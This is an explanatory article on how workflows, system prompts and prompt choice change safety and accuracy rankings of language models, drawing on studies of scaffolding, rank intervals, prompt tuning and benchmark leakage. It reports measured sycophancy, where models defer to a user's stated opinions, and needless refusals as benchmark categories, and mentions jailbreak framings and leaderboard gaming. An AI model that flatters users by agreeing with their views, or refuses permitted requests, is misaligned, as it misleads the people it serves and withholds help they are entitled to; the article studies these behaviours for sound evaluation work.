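Companies often place a model inside a workflow, which is software that calls it several times and combines the results. In *Safety Under Scaffolding*, David Gringras, who also wrote IatroBench, tested six models in four such workflows and collected 60,112 scored answers. The study varies the software around the model, including the number of calls, the information each call receives and the workflow's internal prompts, so it doesn't isolate the effect of the system prompt.

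In the direct arrangement, the model answers in a single call. In ReAct, it can reason in steps and use simple tools such as a calculator. In the critic arrangement, a second copy of the model reviews the answer, and the first copy may then revise it. In map-reduce, the model breaks the question into parts, separate calls answer the parts, and a final call combines the answers.

The four benchmarks cover social bias, common misconceptions, needless refusals and sycophancy. The average share of safe answers across them was 75.9% in the direct arrangement, 75.1% with ReAct and 75.0% with the critic, but 68.6% with map-reduce. The sycophancy results show how much an average can hide. In each of the 500 sycophancy questions, the user reveals an opinion, and the score is the share of answers that don't simply agree with it.

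| Model | Direct | ReAct | Critic | Map-reduce | Change, direct to map-reduce |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 49.0% | 47.2% | 50.2% | 32.2% | −16.8 |
| GPT-5.2 | 42.5% | 41.6% | 45.5% | 45.8% | +3.3 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 34.6% | 41.4% | 37.0% | 30.4% | −4.2 |
| Mistral Large 2 | 32.2% | 30.0% | 31.8% | 33.4% | +1.2 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 11.0% | 10.8% | 15.6% | 29.8% | +18.8 |
| Average | 33.8% | 34.1% | 36.0% | 34.2% | +0.4 |
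| Pairs reversed from direct (of 10) | | 0 | 0 | 3 | |

Map-reduce hardly changed the average, but it lowered Opus by 16.8 points and raised Llama by 18.8 on the same questions. Opus dropped from first place to third, behind GPT-5.2 and Mistral. The reversal between Opus and GPT-5.2 is well supported, with a gap larger than its margin of error both before and after. The other two reversals each involve a gap small enough to be noise. ReAct and the critic left the order of all five models unchanged. (Gemini 3 Pro is missing because a different Gemini model had answered its sycophancy questions by mistake.)

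The information included in the separate calls may explain the opposite shifts. When dividing up a question, Opus passed on the user's politics, values or opinions in 50.4% of cases and Llama in 25.8%. Opus resisted agreeing in 18.7% of the cases where it passed on these details and 46.0% of the cases where it didn't. For Llama, the figures were 12.4% and 35.8%. Leaving out the user's opinion prevents a call from deferring to it, which would help a model as sycophantic as Llama. This analysis was exploratory, and the questions in which a model passes on opinions may differ from the rest in other ways, so it doesn't establish the cause.

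Map-reduce also left the answer options out of nearly all of the separate calls. Gringras put them back for 200 questions on bias and misconceptions, which recovered 40% to 91% of the loss for four models but none of Llama's 7.5-point loss. Much of the apparent drop in safety therefore came from the missing answer options.

Another experiment in the study comes closer to changing only the instructions. Three versions of a workflow made the same four calls but asked for a minimal, moderate or aggressive review of the answer. On 300 questions about bias, moving from minimal to aggressive review widened the gap between the best and worst of six models from about 6 points to 27. Mistral fell from 89.3% to 66.7% and Opus only from 95.0% to 94.0%, but only one pair of models changed order. On 300 questions about misconceptions, aggressive review raised every model's score and left their order unchanged.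 Instructions can therefore affect models very unequally without reordering them, if the models that lose the most already ranked near the bottom.

Gringras used Opus 4.6 to build much of the test software, and an earlier Claude model wrote the sycophancy questions. Either could have favored or hurt Opus, so an independent group needs to confirm its rank. The average loss from map-reduce is still 5.6 points without Opus.

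### What a G between 0 and 0.88 allows

*Safety Under Scaffolding* finds that lasting differences between models explain 1.5% of the variation in the answers, and the interaction between model and benchmark explains 1.9%. How far a model departs from its general level on a particular benchmark therefore matters slightly more than the general level itself. The paper emphasizes that the choice of benchmark explains 33 times as much variation as the choice of workflow (15.1% versus 0.5%), but this difference has little bearing on rankings because it mostly reflects that some benchmarks are harder than others for every model.

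That is why the study's G is low, at 0.251. This value is for five models' average scores across four benchmarks and four workflows. Its 95% interval runs from 0.000 to 0.879, and the two ends would lead to opposite conclusions.

| G | Meaning for a new set of benchmarks and workflows | Expected share of pairs reversed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.000 | The current order says nothing about the new one | 50% |
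| 0.251 | The current order is a weak guide | 42% |
| 0.879 | The current order mostly holds | 16% |

The interval is wide because it comes from only five models. Gringras repeatedly drew five models at random from the original five, with repeats allowed, and recalculated G each time. About a third of these draws leave out Opus 4.6, the clear leader. The other four models have similar averages, between 67.0% and 73.4% in the direct arrangement, so without Opus 4.6 there is little lasting difference to detect. Narrowing the interval would require testing more models rather than more questions.

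The estimate also depends on which benchmarks and models are included. G rises to 0.58 without the sycophancy benchmark, and is 0.37 when Gemini 3 Pro is added back. In both cases the interval still starts at zero. These results give no good reason to approve or reject a model based on a combined safety score, though they don't prove that such a score is useless.

### Why more questions may not help

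As with system prompts, asking more questions reduces only the noise, not the interaction between model and benchmark. In *Safety Under Scaffolding*, that interaction makes up 58.8% of the variation in the analysis of G, so adding questions from the same four benchmarks would leave most of that variation unchanged.

Adding benchmarks would raise G, but slowly. Gringras estimates that tripling the benchmarks to 12 and doubling the workflows to eight would raise it only to 0.51. Even if all of the error shrank in proportion to the number of benchmarks, reaching a G of 0.8 would take nearly 50 benchmarks.

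*CliniCARE-Bench* implies a similar limit. Two single-scenario rankings would have an expected correlation of at most about 0.5, even with unlimited patients in each scenario. More patients would make each ranking more precise by reducing sampling luck, but luck explains at most about 85% of the variation left after accounting for each system's overall level and each scenario's difficulty. The rest comes from systems doing relatively better in some scenarios than in others, and this variation is at least about as large as the lasting differences between the systems.

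Many questions also have no effect on the ranking because every model gets the same result on them. The oncology test had 2,005 questions, including 845 that none of the nine models answered correctly and 78 that all nine did. Together, these 923 questions make up 46% of the test.

Asking the same question again also has limited value, because it does not reveal errors that a system makes every time. Chatrath and colleagues ran each of five systems three times on 148 cases. Depending on the system, 14% to 21% of the cases got the same wrong answer all three times.

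### What a single-scenario leaderboard can support

A single-scenario leaderboard can show large differences on the task it tests. With 30 cases, two systems that are right about 70% of the time need to be roughly 23 points apart before the gap exceeds its 95% margin of error. With 300 cases they need to be about 7 points apart, and with 1,000 about 4. The margins are smaller when the systems tend to fail on the same cases. By this standard, a hospital that wants to audit ketoacidosis care can safely prefer GPT-5.5 to GPT-5.4-mini, even with only 30 cases, but would have no good reason to prefer GPT-5.5, at 90%, to GPT-5.6 Sol, at 87%.

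A hospital can also use such a leaderboard to rule out a system that often fails on a task the hospital needs, even if it does well on others. This depends more on the system's score than on its rank, so it avoids most of the problems with comparing systems that score close together.

The leaderboard is much weaker evidence about other tasks. Someone who chose GPT-5.4-mini because it was best at assessing pneumonia severity would get the worst of the 16 systems for ketoacidosis. When a task has only a few cases, the system with the best average over many related tasks is probably a better choice than the winner on that task, because part of the winner's lead on a small test is luck. The exception is a task where the gaps between systems are very large, as in those three chart-review scenarios.

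A leaderboard for one scenario also can't show how a new system prompt would change the ranking, and that change can differ by scenario. The teen-aware prompt, for example, changed the order of the chatbots much more on relational safety than on medical boundaries. Testing one prompt in many scenarios, or many prompts in one scenario, would miss such differences. A developer whose product covers both medical questions and companionship would need to test the candidate models on both, with the prompt it plans to use.

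## Comparing models under several system prompts

A hospital that uses one system prompt needs a different comparison from the operator of a public leaderboard, but both can follow the same procedure if they first identify the decision that the ranking will inform.

### A testing procedure

1. Write down the decision, the rule for choosing a winner and the smallest difference that would matter. A tester who does this after seeing the scores can often find a rule that favors a preferred model.
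2. Choose framings that match the decision. A hospital with a finished system prompt should test that prompt, some edits it might make later, and no system prompt as a reference point. If the public can write to the service, the hospital should also test jailbreak framings, but report them separately. An average over ordinary and hostile framings describes neither.
3. Run every model on the same questions under every framing, with the model versions and reasoning settings fixed. No model then gets an easier set of questions or a more favorable mix of framings.
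4. Repeat the runs to separate the effect of the prompt from noise. In *The Instability of Safety* (2025), a single answer from Llama 3.1 8B matched the majority verdict from 20 answers on 92.5% of safety prompts. The majority of three answers matched it on 95%.
5. Check the graders on answers from every model and framing, then publish each model's score under each framing and the share of model pairs that reverse. An average alone hides both.

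### Intervals for ranks

The published table should also show how certain each rank is. Neuhof and Benjamini (2026), in *Quantifying Ranking Uncertainty in LLM Benchmarks*, test every pair of models for a reliable difference and correct for the number of tests. Among *K* models, with 1 as the top rank, each model's interval runs between

best plausible rank = 1 + number of models significantly better

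worst plausible rank = K − number of models significantly worse

If two models in a table of ten score significantly better than a given model and five score significantly worse, that model's rank interval is 3 to 5. The tests can also require a minimum difference, such as two points, so that a reliable but trivial lead doesn't count.

The intervals depend on what the tester treats as a sample. Neuhof and Benjamini used MMLU results for 15 models, 57 subjects and 100 variations of the prompt. When they treated the prompts as the sample, the models' ranks were clearly distinct. When they treated the subjects as the sample, many intervals overlapped, and three models could each have ranked fourth. Subjects affected the ranking more than wording did, although rewording a prompt changes it less than adding a new role or safety rule. As with G, a public leaderboard should treat framings as the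 sample, while a hospital with one fixed prompt should treat questions as the sample.

A common shortcut is to resample the data many times and record the range of ranks each model gets. In simulations in *Rank Intervals for Leaderboards* (Neuhof and Benjamini, 2026), these ranges covered the true ranks only 66% of the time when some models were equally good, compared with 98% for intervals built from pairwise tests. The paper also shows how to predict a model's rank on a new task. If we apply that method to framings instead of tasks, we need to test at least nine framings to get an interval that misses the model's rank under at most 20% of new framings, even before allowing for errors in the ranks under each one.

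### Three rules for choosing a model

Suppose a clinic tests four models on triage and plans to use the system prompt in the second column. The scores are invented and give the percentage of correct answers.

| | No system prompt | Clinic's prompt | Be brief | Average | Lowest | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 90 | 84 | 66 | 80 | 66 | 12.5 |
| Model B | 75 | 76 | 80 | 77 | 75 | 2.6 |
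| Model C | 68 | 88 | 72 | 76 | 68 | 10.6 |
| Model D | 61 | 62 | 63 | 62 | 61 | 1.0 |

Model A has the best average score, B has the best worst-case score, and C scores best under the prompt the clinic will deploy. Between any two of the framings, two of the six pairs of models change order.

The average suits a leaderboard or platform whose users write many different prompts, if good results under one prompt can make up for bad results under another. It should weight each framing by its share of use. If half the users asked for brief answers and a quarter used each of the other framings, B would overtake A, 77.8 to 76.5.

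Ranking models by their worst score across framings suits a service where an attacker can choose the framing, or where one kind of failure is too serious for successes elsewhere to offset. However, the ranking depends on a single score per model, which is often noisy. It is also fair only between models tested under the same framings, because adding a framing can lower a model's worst score but never raise it.

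Even a model's worst score under any single system prompt can understate the risk if an attacker can try several framings of the same request. *Same Question, Different Answers* (2026) distinguishes average accuracy over rewordings from strict accuracy, which counts a question only if the model answers every version correctly. A model that scores 80% under each of three framings could have a strict accuracy of only 40% if it fails on different questions each time.

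A clinic that has settled on the wording of its system prompt can compare models by their scores under that prompt. Model C could lose its advantage if the clinic edits the prompt, since the model scores 16 to 20 points lower under the other two framings. The clinic should therefore rerun the test whenever it changes the prompt.

The table supports few conclusions about framings that the clinic did not test. If we treat the three framings as a sample of possible framings, only the difference between B and D is statistically significant. Model A scores 18 points higher than D on average, but its lead ranges from 3 to 29 points, so three framings are too few to establish that A would usually outscore D under other framings.

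### Choosing stability first

Song and colleagues recommend a different rule for high-stakes uses and for software that calls a model many times. The buyer first keeps the models whose scores vary least across system prompts, then picks the one with the highest average score. They argue that an occasional failure, such as an answer in the wrong format, can break a long chain of steps and do more harm than a slightly lower average.

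One objection to this rule is that a stable model can be consistently poor. In the invented table, D comes last under every framing, yet it is the only model that would earn the top stability grade, which goes to the most stable quarter of models. If the buyer also accepted the next grade, the rule would choose B.

This can happen with real scores too. Qwen3-32B earned the top stability grade with an average score of 59.1, while Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite earned the lowest grade with an average of 67.3. The 8-point gap is about three times Flash-Lite's standard deviation of 2.6, so Flash-Lite probably scored higher under most of the prompts. A buyer who wants the top grade doesn't have to choose Qwen, because Seed-1.6 also earned it and has the highest average of all. But a buyer who compares only the grades won't see these differences in scores.

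Setting a minimum score before comparing stability would avoid this. Another option is to subtract a penalty for variation from the average, as Du, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Stability of Prompt Ranking in Large Language Model Evaluation*, do when choosing between prompts:

adjusted score = average − z × (standard deviation / √n)

Here *n* is the number of test conditions and *z* sets the size of the penalty. With z = 1, the adjusted scores in the table are 72.8 for A, 75.5 for B, 69.9 for C and 61.4 for D, so B ranks first. The penalty shrinks as *n* grows because it reflects uncertainty about the average. A buyer who worries about a bad result under a particular prompt should subtract a multiple of the standard deviation instead.

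### Who chooses the prompts

Whoever chooses the prompts can influence which model wins. In *One prompt is not enough*, Kostiuk and Enevoldsen (2026) tested six embedding models, which turn text into lists of numbers that software can search and compare. They used language models to generate roughly 40 sensible prompts for each of 11 tasks. Bge-small ranked last under the benchmark's default prompts, but first when it was given its best prompts and every other model its worst. The same method could put any of the six models first.

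This is an upper limit, because a developer who submits a model to a public leaderboard controls only that model's prompts. In a more realistic test, bge-large rose from fifth to third when it used its best prompts and the others used the defaults. All six models are small and none generates replies, so the effect could be larger or smaller for chatbots.

A developer can gain an unintended advantage by reporting only the score from the best prompt. Messing calculates the expected gain from reporting the best of *K* attempts as the standard deviation of the scores multiplied by the expected maximum of *K* draws from a standard normal distribution. For ten prompts and a standard deviation of 2 points, the gain is about 3 points, enough to change the order of many models with similar scores.

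Selecting the questions can have a similar effect. *Leaderboard Hacking* (2026) moved models up by as many as 15 places on a human-preference leaderboard by adding selected user prompts. For example, adding prompts in Scots raised phi-3-medium from 46th to 32nd.

*Humanity's First Exam* (2026) tests each question in five versions and includes a new version only if at least one of seven models failed it. This is a good way to find weaknesses, but it makes the versions harder than a random set and may put those seven models at a disadvantage to models that weren't used in the selection.

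A tester can limit these problems by choosing the system prompts before running any model, or by picking them at random from a published set. If developers supply their own prompts, the leaderboard should show those results beside the results from a shared prompt.

### One shared prompt or one tuned to each model

A company that adopts a model will usually adjust the prompt until the model works well. Testing models with a shared prompt may therefore underrate a model that would do best with an adjusted prompt, especially if the shared prompt was originally written for a competing model.

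Sadjoli, Siefken and colleagues (2026), in *Optimization before Evaluation*, used software to tune the instructions separately for each of five models on eight tasks. Kendall's tau between the rankings before and after tuning averaged 0.23, ranging from −0.40 for a consulting chatbot to 0.95 for sorting requests to a digital assistant. The researchers tuned each prompt only once, so it is unclear how much the rankings would change if the tuning were repeated. The models date from 2024, and none is a reasoning model.

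*Structured Prompts Improve Evaluation of Language Models* (Aali, Mohsin and colleagues, 2025) compared five prompting methods on seven benchmarks, four of them medical. Giving each model its best method changed the models' ranking on five of the seven. On MedCalc-Bench, which requires calculations from patient notes, o3-mini led Claude 3.7 Sonnet 34.0% to 21.0% with the original prompt. With each model's best method, Claude led 35.3% to 34.7%. Claude's lead is too small to mean much, but o3-mini's 13-point lead disappeared.

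The overall ranking was much more stable. By average score across all seven benchmarks, the six models ranked in the same order with the original prompt as with their best methods. Asking for step-by-step reasoning produced nearly all of the improvement, raising the average score from 61.4% to 66.2%, while the more elaborate tuning methods reached only 66.3%. A well-written shared prompt may therefore provide most of the benefit of tuning. The improvement could be smaller for current models that reason by default, since o3-mini, the only reasoning model in the test, gained the least.

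Tuning also adds uncertainty. Du and colleagues tested 20 prompts on three small models, using five random samples of questions. Even with 200 questions per sample, no prompt came first in more than three of the five samples for any model and task. A tester should therefore choose the tuned prompts on one set of questions and compare the models on another. Each model should also get the same tuning budget, or the ranking will partly reflect differences in tuning effort.

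Tuning a prompt for each model is better for a company that is choosing a model for one task and has the resources to do this for the finalists. A shared prompt is better for a public leaderboard, where outsiders need to repeat the test, and for a company that wants to switch models without rewriting its prompt. For safety tests, the tuning target should also penalize needless refusals.

### Keeping some prompts unpublished

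Once a test is public, its questions can enter training data. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (Qin, Xie and colleagues, 2026) examined 20 benchmarks and found that some base models (models not yet trained to be assistants) could reproduce complete test questions and answers. Giving those questions no credit lowered some models' scores substantially and changed their ranking.

Comparing scores on public questions with scores on equivalent private ones can also suggest that the public questions have leaked into training data. *NitiBench+* (2026), a Thai legal benchmark, cites an earlier private copy of a public arithmetic test on which several families of models did up to 13% worse. In *MCP-Atlas* (2026), which tests how well models use software tools, the difference between public and private scores ranged from −0.8 to +9.6 points, averaging 8.4 for OpenAI's models and 3.8 for open-source models.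 *MCP-Atlas* treats these gaps as a reason to investigate, not as proof of leakage, because the two sets of questions may differ in other ways.

Publishing a test doesn't always distort the ranking. In *GIM* (2026), 47 model configurations ranked almost identically on the public and private questions, with a correlation of about 0.97 between the two sets of ability estimates. A published safety prompt can also make a model look worse than it is. Some models break a rule far more often on a widely circulated prompt than on much shorter versions with the same meaning, though the difference in length may explain part of this.

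Most of this evidence concerns test questions, not system prompts. But a developer could also train a model on a published set of framings, as developers appear to have done with public jailbreaks, so the same precaution makes sense for system prompts.

*NitiBench+* divides its questions into a private test set for the leaderboard, a public validation set and a reserve of 672 questions in case the test set leaks. Scores on the private set are within 0.07 points of those on the full benchmark for all 13 models tested. A new model that does much better on the public set than on the private one was probably trained on the public set. The nonprofit MLCommons similarly divides its safety benchmark, AILuminate, into 12,000 public practice prompts and 12,000 private ones per language (*What is the AILuminate benchmark?*).

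Private questions can still leak, because testing a model through its developer's API means sending the questions to the developer, who may be able to store them. Google DeepMind (2026) describes adding technical and cryptographic protections to the contracts and no-logging rules that already cover outside testers' prompts.

Developers can also learn about hidden questions from their scores if they submit many versions of a model and keep the changes that help. *Revisiting the Task of Building Damage Assessment by Satellite Imaging* (2026) gives the example of the ARC Prize, a reasoning contest that had reported about 10,000 scores on the same 100 private tasks by 2024. Limiting submissions and replacing old questions reduce this risk.

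Secrecy makes it harder for outsiders to find mistakes or bias in the test. Publishing representative examples, the retired questions and the method for writing the prompts would let them check much of the work.

### How many framings to run

The number of answers needed for a full comparison grows quickly. Testing five models with six framings, 300 questions and three repeats produces 27,000 answers to grade. The six to ten wordings that Kishore recommends are a reasonable starting point for a ranking meant to cover many prompts. A clinic with one fixed prompt can use fewer framings and more questions.

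Messing recommends a small pilot to find the largest sources of error. In a test based on AILuminate, using three grading prompts and three judge models instead of one of each cut the standard error by 49% but cost nine times as much. A design with five grading prompts and eight repeats cost 120 times as much as the original and reduced the error by only another 5%. These prompts were for the judges, not the tested models, so the best number of system prompts could be different. On MMLU, once every available question was in use, Messing roughly halved the error at the same large budget by adding prompt variations.

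Statistical models can reduce the cost further by estimating results that the tester did not collect. Polo, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient multi-prompt evaluation of LLMs*, spread a limited number of runs evenly over many prompts and questions, then fit an equation for the chance of a correct answer:

P(correct) = 1 / [1 + exp(β − θ)]

Here θ is how well the model does with a given prompt, and β is the question's difficulty. The researchers use the equation to predict the missing answers, then combine these with the real ones to estimate a score for every prompt. On MMLU, they accurately estimated the spread of a model's scores over 100 prompts with the number of evaluations normally needed for two.

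With this method, Polo and colleagues could often estimate the median score from 200 answers, but they needed more for the lowest and highest scores, so the method saves less work under a worst-case rule. The equation also assumes that a prompt that helps with one question helps with all of them. A safety rule that changes only the answers about emergencies would violate that assumption.

Other methods use results from several models. *CollabEval* (2026) predicts a new model's missing scores from those of related models, then corrects for bias in the predictions. *N²* (2025) estimates how scores vary across prompts by comparing similar models and tasks, and still works with 30% of the entries missing. However, a new model may respond to a system prompt differently from any earlier model, as Grok did to the rule about abstaining. Predictions based on other models could then produce a wrong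 ranking by missing the interaction between model and prompt that the comparison is supposed to measure.

Estimates are therefore most useful for eliminating models that are clearly behind. The tester can then run full tests on the remaining models under the most important framings, including the exact prompt the service will use.
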